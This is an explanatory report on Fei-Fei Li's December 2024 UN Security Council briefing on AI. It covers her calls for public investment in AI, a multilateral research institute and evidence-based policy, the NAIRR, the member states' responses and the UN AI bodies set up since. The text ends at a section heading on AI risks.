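# Fei-Fei Li's briefing to the UN Security Council on artificial intelligence, 19 December 2024

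## What was the meeting, and why was Fei-Fei Li there?

On 19 December 2024, Fei-Fei Li, a computer science professor at Stanford University, briefed the United Nations Security Council on artificial intelligence (AI). She spoke by video link to the meeting in New York, which US Secretary of State Antony Blinken chaired. She wanted governments to invest public money in AI, set up an international research institute, and base AI policy on evidence. The Council also heard from UN Secretary-General António Guterres and Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta.

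### The Council and the briefing

The Security Council is the UN body responsible for international peace and security. Five of its 15 members (China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States) are permanent and can veto resolutions. The General Assembly, where every member state has a vote, elects the other ten for two-year terms. Under the UN Charter, all member states agree to carry out the Council's decisions, so the Council, unlike the Assembly, can impose sanctions or authorise the use of force.

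The Council presidency passes to a new member each month, in English alphabetical order. The country that holds it chairs the meetings, draws up the month's programme and usually adds a subject or two. The United States held it in December 2024. The AI briefing was one of its "signature events", according to Security Council Report's *Artificial Intelligence* (2024), a preview by an independent organisation that follows the Council's work. A minister may chair a meeting instead of the ambassador, as Blinken did for this one, a month before the Biden administration left office.

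A Security Council briefing requires no decision. Invited speakers inform the members, and the members make statements. To bind anyone, the Council would have to adopt a resolution, which takes nine votes and no veto. Even a presidential statement, which is not binding, needs the agreement of all 15 members. Briefers cannot vote or propose a text. Li could realistically get only a hearing before 15 governments, three of them represented by their foreign ministers, and a place in the official record.

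That record, the UN Security Council's *Maintenance of international peace and security* (2024), covers the Council's 9,821st meeting. Blinken opened it at 9.35 a.m. and it closed at 11.50 a.m. The members adopted the agenda, then heard from Guterres, LeCun and Li, in that order. Blinken then made a statement for the United States, and the other members followed, with Japan's delegate speaking last. The record shows no decision on AI.

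Before a meeting like this the presidency circulates a concept note, a short paper that tells members what it hopes they will discuss. In theirs, as Security Council Report summarised it, US diplomats asked:

- how countries can ensure that people develop and use AI responsibly;
- how to govern AI so that it contributes to peace and security and narrows digital divides, the gaps between those who have computing, connectivity and skills and those who do not;
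- what more states can do to identify and reduce AI's risks without creating a patchwork of rules that hampers innovation and keeps the benefits from developing countries;
- what more they can do to put safeguards on military uses of AI.

Li's speech fits the first three questions well. On the fourth, she said almost nothing beyond briefly mentioning the misuse of autonomous systems. Guterres discussed the military side and repeated his call for a ban on lethal autonomous weapons.

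### What the UN had already done on AI

The Council held its first formal meeting on AI on 18 July 2023, according to Security Council Report, after formal meetings on technology and peacekeeping in August 2021 and on technology and security in May 2022. Guterres briefed the 2023 meeting too, and welcomed calls from some governments for a new UN body to govern AI. *A New Agenda for Peace*, a policy brief he issued the same month, suggested possible models for such a body, among them the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites, and the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which assesses published science.

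In October 2023 Guterres set up a High-level Advisory Body on AI to work out what the UN should do. Its members decided against recommending an AI agency for the time being, though they thought states might need one with powers of verification and enforcement if the risks grew. They proposed lighter measures instead: a scientific panel, a policy dialogue, a global fund for AI and a network to build skills and capacity in poorer countries.

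Meanwhile, on 21 March 2024, the General Assembly adopted its first resolution on AI, 78/265, a US-led text on safe and trustworthy AI for sustainable development. On 1 July it adopted resolution 78/311, a Chinese-led text on helping countries build AI capacity. Both passed by consensus, and neither is legally binding. Two groups of supporting countries formed afterwards, one led by the United States and Morocco and the other by China and Zambia, so by the time Li spoke, the two leading AI powers were running separate diplomatic efforts.

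The Netherlands and South Korea proposed a third text, on military AI. The Assembly's First Committee, which handles disarmament, approved it by 165 votes to two, with six abstentions. Russia was the only Security Council member to vote against it. The full Assembly had not yet voted on the text by the day of the briefing.

The broadest commitment came on 22 September 2024, when world leaders at the UN's Summit of the Future adopted the Global Digital Compact. Member states promised to establish an Independent International Scientific Panel on AI and to start a Global Dialogue on AI Governance. Guterres told the Council that the compact was the first framework on AI governance to win universal endorsement. Neither the panel nor the dialogue had been set up by the December meeting, and he urged governments to move quickly.

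Most of the UN's work on AI was therefore happening outside the Security Council. Security Council Report expected members to disagree about whether it should stay there. Some would want the Council to keep up with technology so that it could anticipate threats. In October 2024, in a statement Switzerland drafted, the Council had committed to looking at scientific advances more systematically. Others, especially Russia, preferred to leave AI to the General Assembly and specialised forums.

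### Fei-Fei Li's background

Li told the Council that Blinken had invited her. Four parts of her career help to explain the choice.

The oldest is ImageNet, a very large collection of labelled photographs that Li and her collaborators built to train and test computer vision systems. It was accompanied by a yearly contest in recognising what the pictures showed. In 2012 a neural network running on graphics chips won the contest by a wide margin, and much of the field switched to that approach within a few years. Today's large AI models grew out of that switch, which is also why they need so much data and computing power. Li told the Council that this need was concentrating AI in a few companies and countries, a trend her own dataset had helped to start.

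Li also co-founded the Stanford Institute for Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence (HAI). She and the institute use "human-centered AI" to mean developing AI to serve human needs, dignity and control. Before co-founding HAI, she spent a sabbatical from Stanford in 2017 and 2018 as a vice president at Google and chief scientist for AI at its cloud computing business, according to Stanford HAI's *Fei-Fei Li*.

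The other two are advisory posts. Li sat on the federal task force that planned the National AI Research Resource (NAIRR), a US programme to give researchers access to computing power, data and models, which she cited to the Council as an example for other countries. She was also advising the UN Secretary-General as a member of his Scientific Advisory Board, which studies how science and technology can help to meet the UN's development goals.

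Li gave her own views, in an individual capacity, according to a footnote in the text that Stanford published, *Artificial Intelligence and the Maintenance of International Peace and Security* (Li, 2024). The footnote also lists her positions as Stanford professor, co-director of HAI, chair of AI4ALL (a non-profit that works to widen access to AI education) and member of three American academies.

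Li co-founded World Labs in 2024 to work on spatial intelligence, meaning AI that can perceive and interact with three-dimensional space. Early in her speech she named spatial intelligence as her recent focus and linked it to some of the field's most exciting frontiers, giving robots in disaster zones, precision farming and medical imaging as examples. She did not mention the company, and neither did Blinken when he introduced her. He gave her Stanford posts and her seat on the advisory board, but for LeCun he gave both his job at Meta and his chair at New York University.

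There are reasons not to make too much of this. World Labs had announced itself publicly three months earlier, and the footnote was not a full list, since it also leaves out the Scientific Advisory Board, which Li discussed in the speech. She did not ask for money or favourable rules specifically for spatial intelligence. Still, a delegate who knew only what was said in the chamber would have taken the passage on spatial intelligence as a professor's account of a research field, without knowing that she also had a company in it.

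Li's position has changed since the meeting. On 28 September 2026, World Labs (2026) announced an agreement to join AMD, a US chipmaker that competes with Nvidia, where Li would become an executive vice president and chief scientist, working directly with the chief executive, Lisa Su. World Labs gave no price, but *AMD acquires startup cofounded by ‘godmother of AI’ Fei-Fei Li* (Oreskovic, 2026) put it at $8.2 billion. *AMD, '월드랩스' 인수 완료…페이페이 리 앞세워 '피지컬 AI' 공략* (Kwon, 2026) reported that AMD announced the completion of the purchase on 16 November, and that its filing with the US securities regulator dates the closing to 13 November. AMD paid in stock, issuing 14,978,322 shares to World Labs' owners. Stanford's HAI lists Li as its Founding Director and as Sequoia Professor of Computer Science.

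### The speech and its three versions

The speech runs to about three pages in print. Li opened by describing the promise of AI and warning that people can misuse the same capabilities. She argued that a few corporations and countries do most of the innovating because training AI systems takes so much compute and data, and that governments should respond with a "moonshot mentality", meaning sustained public spending on research, education and shared computing. She then proposed a multilateral AI research institute, made up of a network of research hubs, that would pool countries' resources and set norms for responsible AI. She also called for fair access to AI tools and training in poorer regions. Finally, she said that researchers still know too little about the scale of AI's known risks, and that a global research agenda should fill the gaps and guide policy. She closed by urging the Council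 to act "with urgency and unity".

Three versions of this are in circulation. Stanford published Li's own text. The UN published an edited verbatim record, which is the official one. There is also an automatic transcript from the United Nations, which carries a notice that speech-recognition software produced it and that it has no official standing. In substance they agree. The differences that a careful reader might trip over are these:

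| Point | Stanford's text | Verbatim record | Automatic transcript |
|---|---|---|---|
| The proposed institute | Capitalised, with the acronym MAIRI and a link to a Stanford white paper | Lower case, no acronym | Lower case, with the acronym |
| Who holds most AI innovation | "a few large corporations" | "a few very large corporations" | As in the record |
| The "moonshot mentality" | "what I call" | "what we call" | As in the record |
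| Li's early departure | An apology for leaving a few minutes early, owing to a prior engagement | Nothing | A shorter apology, with no reason given |
| Addressee of the final appeal | "you" | "the Security Council" | "you" |

Where the official record and the transcript agree with each other but differ from Stanford's text, Li most likely changed a word or two as she spoke. Where only the record differs, UN editors probably made the changes, which include replacing "humanity" with "humankind" and "compute" with "computing", and trimming the courtesies. The missing apology doesn't matter. The missing acronym, MAIRI, matters more because it is the name of a specific proposal that Stanford had already published, and someone who reads only the official record could think Li was presenting the idea for the first time.

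The record also gives no hint that Li was somewhere else. In the transcript Blinken introduces her as "joining us virtually", and the United Nations' *Security Council Debates Use of Artificial Intelligence in Conflicts*, a press summary issued after the meeting, has her speaking by videoconference. (The summary also puts her ahead of LeCun, which was not the order in the chamber.)

The transcript gets names wrong, giving LeCun as "Jan Laakmann" and "Yang Lekun", and Li as "Ms. Lee". A misplaced full stop is a more serious error because it changes the meaning of Li's appeal. In the other two versions, she urges the Council to act with urgency and unity, then begins a new sentence about what "we" can achieve through public-sector leadership, global collaboration and evidence-based policymaking. The software ran the two sentences together, so Li seems to be telling the Council to do all three.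 In her own text, she asked the Council only for urgency and unity. She addressed her requests for money and shared research to governments in general, which makes sense because the Security Council has no research budget.

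## What did Li ask governments to invest in, and would it work?

Li's first request was for public money. Her argument for it runs in four steps:

1. Training AI systems takes vast amounts of data and compute, meaning the computing power needed to train and run them.
2. So a few large corporations and countries do much of the innovating.
3. If that continues, the benefits of AI may not reach everyone, and the systems may not reflect the needs and values of most of humanity.
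4. Governments should therefore invest in AI themselves.

Li asked governments to invest in basic research, education and workforce development, and platforms through which countries could work together. She did not present this as a substitute for rules, but urged governments to see AI "not just as a technology to regulate but as a strategic asset". She also called the companies' work a needed perspective.

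Li did not say how much governments should invest, who would fund it or by when. When John F. Kennedy asked Congress for the original moonshot in May 1961, he set a deadline of the end of the decade and put the price at $531 million for the coming year and another $7 billion to $9 billion over the next five. The omission is forgivable in a short speech, but it means nobody can check whether the investment Li had in mind would be big enough. The best available test is the programme she held up as an example, the NAIRR.

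### The NAIRR on paper and in practice

The National AI Initiative Act of 2020 ordered the creation of the task force on which Li sat. The task force's final report, in January 2023, put the cost of the NAIRR at $2.6 billion over six years. Of that, $2.25 billion would pay for computing, data and other resources, and another $55 million to $65 million a year would fund the organisation running the programme.

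Congress did not provide the money. In October 2023 President Biden issued an executive order telling the National Science Foundation (NSF), the main federal funder of academic computer science, to start a pilot, which opened in January 2024 with resources lent by agencies and companies. *NSF Just Made the NAIRR Permanent* (2026), a post by the grant-writing software company Granted AI, describes a patchwork of federal supercomputers, cloud credits from industry, datasets and pre-trained models. The programme was meant to give researchers an alternative to the big companies' resources, but it has depended partly on gifts from those companies. At the launch, Nvidia pledged $30 million worth of computing and software, and Microsoft pledged $20 million in cloud credits.

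Researchers apply to the NAIRR for computing time or access to a model, not for a cash grant. The programme allocates these monthly, according to Granted AI. Lecturers can request a classroom allocation, and people who only want to experiment can use a "sandbox", an environment kept apart from the main systems. NSF counts more than 800 research projects supported since the launch, with over 25 private-sector partners. Bruch (2026), in *Strengthening America’s AI Ecosystem*, reports about 900 research teams and educators across all 50 states in the first two and a half years. These figures show there was demand for the service, but they don't measure how much computing each recipient got.

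The pilot was due to expire in January 2026. On 1 September NSF announced that it would follow the pilot with a NAIRR Operations Center, giving the San Diego Supercomputer Center $35 million over five years to set it up and run it with the Texas Advanced Computing Center. Staff there will build a single national portal, coordinate the organisations that supply computing and data, train and support users, and move the useful parts of the pilot into a lasting service. Bruch describes the strategy as joining up existing facilities rather than building separate ones. The award therefore pays mainly for coordination, and at $7 million a year it is roughly an eighth of the task force's estimate of the annual cost of running a full NAIRR.

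The NAIRR's future is somewhat less secure than Government Executive's *The National Science Foundation is building out the government’s AI research infrastructure* (2026) and Granted AI suggest when they describe it as becoming a permanent part of NSF's work. The award has an end date, Congress decides the money year by year, and no law yet requires the programme to exist. The CREATE AI Act would require it, and the House Science Committee approved the bill by 29 votes to none on 25 June 2026. That vote is the latest action listed in LegiScan's *CREATE AI Act of 2025* (2025), a bill-tracking page archived in early September. Unless both chambers pass the bill before the current Congress ends in early January 2027, its supporters will have to reintroduce it. Jay Obernolte, the Republican who sponsors it, is also working with the Democrat Lori Trahan on a broader draft that would write the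 NAIRR into law but also override many state AI laws, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). Overriding state laws is far more contentious than providing universities with computing power.

The budget is uncertain too. Congress gave the pilot $30 million for fiscal 2026, out of $8.75 billion for NSF, according to Federal Budget IQ's *FY26 Appropriations*. For 2027 the Trump administration proposed cutting NSF's budget by 55%, though R&D World found that the same proposals included $1.2 billion for AI supercomputers at two national laboratories, Argonne and Oak Ridge. NSF's *FY 2027 Budget Request to Congress* (2026) supports moving the NAIRR beyond the pilot stage but would cut the agency's AI funding by about a third, from $965 million in 2025 to $655 million. Congress had already refused cuts on that scale for 2026, so the request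 is a weak guide to what NSF will get. NSF has also kept starting new programmes. In August 2026 it announced the State and Regional AI Infrastructure Hubs, a $100 million effort to widen access to computing through regional partnerships.

### Testing the argument

The first two steps of Li's argument hold up well. Companies produced more than 90% of the notable AI models of 2025, according to Stanford's AI Index (cited in Klosowski, 2026, *US should help hospitals and universities build AI*). The index comes from Li's own institute, HAI, but others can easily check its count of models. Production is also geographically concentrated. In the previous year's edition, US organisations accounted for 40 of the notable models of 2024, Chinese ones for 15 and all of Europe for three.

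Cost is a large part of the reason. The 2024 edition estimated that OpenAI used $78 million of compute to train GPT-4 and Google used $191 million to train Gemini Ultra, both 2023 models. These estimates exclude salaries and failed experiments. Congress's entire 2026 appropriation for the NAIRR pilot would have covered less than 40% of the compute used to train GPT-4.

Her third step, from who builds AI to who benefits from it, is weaker. People benefit from vaccines and aircraft that their countries could not have developed, and the same could be true of AI. Concentration more directly affects which problems get studied. Klosowski's example is a rare medical complication. Each hospital may see too few cases to study it alone and may have good reasons to keep its records on site, while a university that could lead the research may lack the computing power. A company looking for a large market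 has little reason to take on this research. Public money might well make it possible.

Whether public money could change who builds the leading models is another matter. In January 2025, two weeks after the briefing, Microsoft said it would spend about $80 billion on AI data centres in its financial year to June. That works out at $219 million a day, or $9.1 million an hour. Here is how long Microsoft would need, at that rate, to spend some of the public sums above:

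| Public money | Amount | Microsoft's spending time |
|---|---|---|
| NAIRR pilot, fiscal 2026 | $30 million | 3.3 hours |
| NAIRR Operations Center, five years | $35 million | 3.8 hours |
| All NSF funding for AI, fiscal 2025 | $965 million | 4.4 days |
| The task force's full NAIRR, six years | $2.6 billion | 12 days |

The comparison is rough, because Microsoft's data centres both train AI and run it for paying customers, and the NAIRR's $30 million excludes donated computing and supercomputers funded from other budgets. Still, no reasonable correction would close the gap, and several other companies spend at a similar level. If the aim is for universities to compete with the most capable general-purpose models, even the task force's plan was far too small.

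Li's defenders can reply that most public-interest work doesn't need a frontier model. A hospital can check whether a diagnostic tool works on its own patients without training anything on the scale of GPT-4. Researchers can study why models fail, or adapt an existing one to crop diseases, with a modest computing allocation. In a larger project, the non-profit Allen Institute for AI is leading work on fully open models for scientists in fields such as biology and materials science. NSF contributed $75 million and Nvidia $77 million. The combined $152 million is a large sum for academic research, but less than Google's estimated computing bill for one model in 2023.

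This reply seems right to me as far as research and applications go, but it has limits.

Safety testing of frontier models is cheap compared with training them, but outside testers need the developer's permission to look inside a closed model, and public computing wouldn't give them that. University projects, however many and however well supported, wouldn't give other countries much say over the general-purpose systems their citizens use. The NAIRR serves only US researchers, but Li wanted the effort "scaled globally", which raises the question of who would pay for countries that can't.

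### Two other remedies: open models and smaller ones

LeCun was also worried about concentration, and said many governments would find it unacceptable for a handful of companies to control their citizens' "digital diet". But his remedy relies on sharing foundation models, which are large models that developers train on broad data and then fine-tune for particular uses. Training the foundation model is the expensive part, so if somebody does it once and gives the model away, a ministry or a start-up only has to pay for the fine-tuning and for the computers to run the result.

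His two conditions were that foundation models be free and open source and that data centres around the world share the work of training them. Governments would help by collecting cultural material in all languages, providing supercomputers in several regions and removing regulatory obstacles to open models. He cited Meta's own Llama models as evidence. According to the UN Security Council record, he said people had downloaded them 650 million times since mid-2023 and published 85,000 models derived from them.

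Those figures are good evidence that open models spread the ability to adapt AI, but they show less about who controls the original. Meta trained Llama, chose what went into it and wrote the licence. The licence requires the very largest companies to ask for permission, and the Open Source Initiative, which maintains the standard definition of open source, does not accept it as open source. Meta could also stop releasing its models openly. In July 2025 its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, wrote that the company would have to be careful about what it chose to open source. LeCun told the Council that free and open models would "inevitably" dominate because infrastructure software always ends up open, and he gave mobile networks as an example of entirely open-source infrastructure. That example is wrong, because operators buy much of their network software from companies such as Ericsson, Nokia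 and Huawei, which keep it proprietary.

LeCun's second condition, shared training, would deal with the control problem, since no single company would own the result. It's also technically harder than the first. In ordinary training, thousands of chips in one place exchange updates constantly, and links between continents are too slow for that. Engineers can get round this by letting each site work alone for many steps before it shares its changes. In November 2024 the start-up Prime Intellect used this approach to train a model with 10 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that a model learns) across three continents. The largest Llama model at the time had 405 billion. Somebody would still have to pay for the regional supercomputers, so LeCun's plan needs much of the public investment Li asked for.

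Yejin Choi, a colleague of Li's at Stanford HAI, questioned the need for so much computing. In a briefing to the Council on 24 September 2025, she argued that the field had put too much of its energy and money into scaling, which means using ever more data and computing power (Choi, 2025, *A Call for Expanding the AI Frontier for All*). She wanted systems that learn from far less data, adapt through interaction and recognise what they do not know. She pointed out that children get their common sense by observing the world, without reading vast amounts of text. She also wanted developers to rethink training data and tests from the start, because the leading models perform worse in many languages other than English.

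If this worked, it would weaken the first step of Li's argument, and there was already some evidence that it could work. A week after Li spoke, the Chinese company DeepSeek released its V3 model and put the computing cost of the final training run at $5.6 million, a small fraction of the estimate for GPT-4. That figure excludes earlier research and experiments, and DeepSeek already had a large stock of chips. Even so, a national research programme could afford $5.6 million.

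But large companies can use efficient methods too. A technique that lets a university do more with 100 chips may also let a company do more with 100,000, so cheaper training can bring more people into the field without helping them catch up with the leading companies. Choi's proposal also depends on research that may not succeed, and she described several of the central questions as unsolved. She asked governments to fund this research because markets favour short-term, profitable work. She also asked for shared public compute for universities and for countries that would otherwise lack it. Like Li, she did not say how much money this would require.

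## What international research institute did Li propose, and has one been built?

Li also asked for a multilateral AI research institute, a network of research hubs that would bring together experts from many disciplines and pool resources across nations. It would also set global norms for AI, "rooted in democratic values and a commitment to international peace and security". She did not say which countries would belong, where the hubs would be or who would pay for them.

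Two years later, no government appears to have founded the institute Li proposed, although several other bodies do parts of its intended work. Most of the details missing from her proposal are in the Stanford white paper on the Multilateral AI Research Institute (MAIRI), but that version differs from hers in important ways, above all in who could join.

### Where the idea came from

MAIRI began as part of a plan for competing with China. The National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence's *A Favorable International Technology Order*, a chapter of its March 2021 final report to Congress and the president, argued that the United States could not counter the technological ambitions of authoritarian rivals alone. The chapter proposed that the United States set up MAIRI on American soil with close allies, with NSF leading and the US government paying the start-up costs, including the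 building. MAIRI would then try to join a wider network of research institutes, whereas Li proposed an institute that was itself the network.

Stanford HAI, the institute Li co-founded, published a paper with a fuller design in May 2022. Li was not among its eight authors, but one of them, Christie Lawrence, had worked on the original recommendation at the commission.

In *Enhancing International Cooperation in AI Research*, Zhang, Lawrence and colleagues argued that AI research was becoming too expensive and complex for countries to duplicate each other's work. They also cited a Georgetown University analysis of research published from 2010 to 2019, which found that papers with authors from several countries were more often highly cited, and those from four or more countries most often. This is weak evidence for building an institute, because leading researchers get more invitations to join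 international projects and would probably be cited often anyway. The cost argument is stronger. The Large Hadron Collider, the particle accelerator at CERN near Geneva, cost an estimated $4.75 billion to build, and thousands of scientists share it. Zhang and colleagues said they did not envisage MAIRI on that scale.

### How the Stanford version would work

A US university would host MAIRI and run it day to day. Permanent staff would work in a laboratory there on basic research, applied research and AI governance. Visitors would come for workshops, fellowships and short residencies, and others could take part remotely. Researchers would start with commercial cloud services for compute, and MAIRI could build its own shared facility later. NSF's existing AI institutes at other American universities might serve as satellite centres.

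Setting it up would go roughly like this:

1. Congress authorises the money, and NSF signs a cooperative agreement with the host university. This resembles a grant, except that NSF stays substantially involved.
2. The US government chooses the first foreign partners.
3. The partner governments negotiate a founding agreement covering budgets, new members, intellectual property, data sharing, privacy and research security. Individual projects can then start without negotiating all this again.
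4. Members contribute on a sliding scale according to their resources. Hardware, datasets and staff count as well as cash.
5. A governing body of member governments sets the strategy and broad research priorities. An independent academic committee chooses the projects through open competition.

The last step is meant to protect the research, though the protection is only partial. A government on the governing body could not award money to its favourite laboratory or stop a study because the results might embarrass it, but it could still argue for leaving a whole subject off the list of priorities.

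Zhang and colleagues compared three ways of funding and organising MAIRI:

| Form | Existing example | Main attraction | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| NSF cooperative agreement | National AI Research Institutes, with up to $4 million a year each | Quick to start, flexible, and open to foreign money and staff | Small budgets |
| Federally funded research and development centre | SLAC, a particle physics laboratory run by Stanford, with $1.73 billion over five years | Large, stable funding | Slow to establish, with the US government as its main client |
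| Endowment | US–Israel Binational Science Foundation | Investment income pays for research, with low overheads | Income can fall behind costs, and the US government has little control over timing |

Zhang and colleagues chose the cooperative agreement mainly for its speed. Much of the value of a federally funded centre comes from access to government data, which foreign researchers might not be allowed to see. An endowment can fail to keep up with costs. The US–Israel foundation said it was struggling with rising research costs because nobody had added to its endowment since 1984. Zhang and colleagues kept both forms open as later options.

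Their choice makes sense for getting started, but it makes pooling resources harder. They gave no budget for MAIRI. If it received the same $4 million a year as one of NSF's AI institutes, it could pay for workshops, fellowships and some useful studies, but not much compute, so other members would have to contribute far more. The design also depends on NSF's uncertain budget.

### Who would be allowed to join?

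In the white paper, Zhang and colleagues proposed MAIRI for "like-minded" countries and wrote that it would reinforce US leadership in AI research. They noted nine countries with which the United States already worked closely, but did not formally recommend them: Australia, Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, New Zealand, South Korea and the United Kingdom.

Li presented the institute to a Council that includes China and Russia, and dropped both the "like-minded" condition and the talk of US leadership. Elsewhere in the speech she said she wanted no country left behind. But she kept the phrase "democratic values". A delegate could reasonably have read it as a condition of membership, which would exclude China and Russia, or only as a description of how the institute should behave, which would make her proposal quite different from the white paper's. Li did not say which she meant.

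There is a good practical case for starting small, because nine governments can agree on data sharing and intellectual property much faster than 193 can, and are more likely to trust each other with research that has military uses. Politics can disrupt research cooperation even in fields with far less military relevance. CERN let its cooperation agreement with Russia expire on 30 November 2024, less than three weeks before Li spoke, because of the invasion of Ukraine. Digital Watch's *Smart Regulation Rightsizing Governance for the AI Revolution* (2026) reports that Bella Wilkinson, a policy researcher, argued more broadly at a February 2026 panel that universal agreement on AI governance was out of reach for now, but that coalitions could make progress on particular problems, including by pooling compute.

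The strongest argument for universal membership concerns norms. A government has little reason to follow rules it had no part in writing, least of all when they come from an institute founded to outcompete it. There is also a scientific argument. Zhang and colleagues themselves wrote that fair medical AI needs data from populations around the world, which a group of nine rich countries would have trouble supplying. Narayanan and Danish (2026) argue in *Leading Global Artificial Intelligence Governance from Outcomes to Impact* that governance processes need to fit together and include the Global South equitably if AI is to help with development.

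The difficulty comes from asking one institute both to run a laboratory and to set global norms. A small group of countries is better placed to run a laboratory, but it cannot make its norms global just by calling them that. Access is an easier problem, because countries can use a computer they didn't pay for. A small group could reserve some of its compute and fellowships for researchers from countries that contribute nothing. The white paper treats access mainly as a benefit of membership, so that part of the design would have to change to meet Li's aim of leaving nobody behind.

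### How Council members responded

No member mentioned the institute in the statements that followed, so none offered to host or fund it. Mrs. Rodrigues-Birkett of Guyana came closest when she urged the Council to consider how to advance recommendations "including those proposed at today's meeting", but she did not say which ones. Delegations usually bring prepared statements to these meetings, so their silence is poor evidence that they disliked the idea.

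According to the UN Security Council record, China's ambassador, Fu Cong, opposed rules written by a small number of countries and imposed on others, along with "discriminatory barriers based on ideological differences". He wanted the UN to be the main channel for governing AI. He was not replying to Li, but his objection applies to an institute that admits members according to their political values, and it would have been an obstacle to creating one.

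Russia's Vassily Nebenzia rejected the Security Council as a place to deal with AI, arguing that a global issue should not be confined to 15 members. He also accused the United States of promoting fair competition in its General Assembly resolution while blacklisting Russian technology companies, including four eight days earlier. He announced an AI network for the BRICS countries (a group that includes Brazil, Russia, India, China and South Africa) and other interested states, and promised technical help for poorer countries.

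Poorer members emphasised money and skills more. Guyana and Sierra Leone backed the global AI fund that the UN's High-level Advisory Body had proposed. Guyana also welcomed the proposed network of training centres, and Sierra Leone wanted technology transfers and help building local expertise and regulatory institutions. Ecuador's foreign minister called the idea of an AI panel similar to the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change "an interesting one".

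Two of the richer members described work already under way. The United Kingdom had given £58 million for research on responsible AI in six African countries. Blinken, the American chair, spoke just after Li and pointed to the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, launched a month earlier, whose researchers were working on shared tests for AI systems. In effect, he was describing a working alternative to part of the institute she had proposed.

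Li had more support for her claim that digital divides affect global stability as well as fairness. Guterres had warned of "perpetual instability" in a world of AI haves and have-nots. Algeria's ambassador said the divide was about sovereignty, because countries that depend on others for AI have less control over their own future. Even Nebenzia called technological inequality one of the main threats connected with AI.

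Mr. Kanu of Sierra Leone gave the most concrete explanation. He argued that where digital infrastructure is still developing, AI-enabled disinformation campaigns could destabilise fragile societies and undermine elections. This is plausible, though nobody at the meeting offered evidence of how large the effect was. Wider access can also create security problems. Ecuador worried about terrorists and criminals getting the same tools, and a country that moves its power grid or tax records online gives hackers more to attack. The stability argument therefore supports paying for training and cybersecurity along with access, because cheap access alone could make some countries less safe.

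### What exists in late 2026

In August 2025, the General Assembly adopted resolution 79/325 by consensus, creating the Scientific Panel and the Global Dialogue promised in the Global Digital Compact. But in February 2026, the Assembly appointed the panel's 40 members by a vote of 117 to two. The United States, MAIRI's intended founder, voted against, although the panel is a much more modest form of scientific cooperation than MAIRI.

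The panel first met in March 2026 and published a preliminary report on 1 July. According to Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026), the report covers seven areas, from advances in AI science to child safety, and is meant to give every government a shared evidence base. This is close to what Ecuador had in mind, but the panel's members assess other people's research and have no laboratory or shared compute. They inform rules but do not write them. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* says the panel must balance governments' need for assessments that take account of political realities with scientists' need for enough independence to make those assessments credible.

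The Global Dialogue first met in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published* puts attendance at more than 3,000, with delegations from 163 countries and over 60 ministers. EJIL: Talk!'s *Dialogue as Governance* (2026), an international law blog post, puts it at more than 4,200, from nearly 170 states. On either count, the meeting was far more inclusive than any club of like-minded countries.

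The discussions also showed why Li's norms would be hard to agree on. The co-chairs listed human rights among four areas of emerging convergence, according to *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, a summary by the UN's digital technology office (ODET). But the statement by the Group of 77 and China, the largest bloc of developing countries, did not mention human rights, dignity or freedom, according to EJIL: Talk!. The European Union, Australia and Uruguay all referred explicitly to human rights law. Japan's statement also left out human rights, so the split was not simply between democracies and autocracies. Among the recurring themes, the bloggers thought access to AI was the one on which governments might make commitments.

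The second Dialogue will take place in New York on 3 and 4 May 2027. Its co-chairs, from Saint Kitts and Nevis and South Korea, must also hold talks to find "common understandings" on AI governance priorities, according to the Center on International Cooperation's *Connecting the IISP-AI to the Second Global Dialogue on AI* (2026). These will feed into a review of the Global Digital Compact that September.

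Outside the UN, China has led the founding of the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO), headquartered in Shanghai. Twenty-nine countries signed the agreement to establish it on 16 July 2026. *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026), published by China's state news agency Xinhua, names Russia, Indonesia, Pakistan, Kazakhstan and Laos among the other founders. Like MAIRI, WAICO is hosted by a leading power that founded it with a limited group of partners. WAICO's announced aims are cooperation and governance, and the Xinhua article mentions no joint laboratory or shared compute.

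The network of safety institutes is the closest equivalent to MAIRI's small founding group. It began with the European Union and nine countries, including the United States and six of the nine that Zhang and colleagues had named. Its members run joint testing exercises but have no shared laboratory.

Europe has gone furthest in sharing compute. The EuroHPC Joint Undertaking buys supercomputers with money from the EU and participating countries. Nine days before Li's speech, it chose its first seven "AI Factories", which offer computing time and support to researchers and companies. In November 2025 the European Commission launched a pilot called RAISE, a virtual institute for pooling compute, data and researchers to use AI in science. Together, the AI Factories and RAISE look much like Li's network of hubs, except that they mainly serve Europeans.

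Here is how these bodies compare on MAIRI's four main functions:

| Body | Research | Shared compute | Norms | Training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scientific Panel | Reviews existing work | No | Informs them | No |
| Global Dialogue | No | No | Discusses them | No |
| UN capacity-building network and proposed fund | Not the main purpose | Possible, if the fund gets money | No | Yes, the main purpose |
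| WAICO | None announced | None announced | Among its aims | Unclear |
| Safety institutes' network | On testing AI systems | No | Shared testing methods | Limited |
| EuroHPC and RAISE | Yes | Yes, mainly for Europe | No | Yes, mainly for Europe |

For countries outside Europe without much computing power, the proposed Global Fund for AI matters most. Guterres said in February 2026 that the target was $3 billion, and in July he promised to present recommendations for the fund soon, according to Global Issues' *Guterres* (2026). He also said that more than 20 countries, including China, had nominated centres for the UN's capacity-building network. That network could begin with existing universities and training centres, but the fund needs donors. Guterres leaves office at the end of December, and Hickok, Rotenberg and colleagues (2026), in *A Defining Moment for the United Nations and the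 Future of AI*, call this a critical moment for AI governance. His successor will probably have to raise the $3 billion.

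## What did Li say about AI's risks, and what have other experts told the Council?

Li's third request was for evidence-based AI policy. She named "algorithmic bias, disinformation, and misuse of autonomous systems" as known risks. She proposed a global research agenda to establish their scale and impact and to guide "targeted interventions". Li said people could overcome these problems through collaboration and ingenuity.

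She said little else about risk and did not mention nuclear weapons, cyberattacks, biological weapons or humans losing control of AI. Other experts have since talked to the Council mostly about the last three. Within six months of the speech, Li had also put her name to a report that treated them as serious risks.

### The three risks Li named

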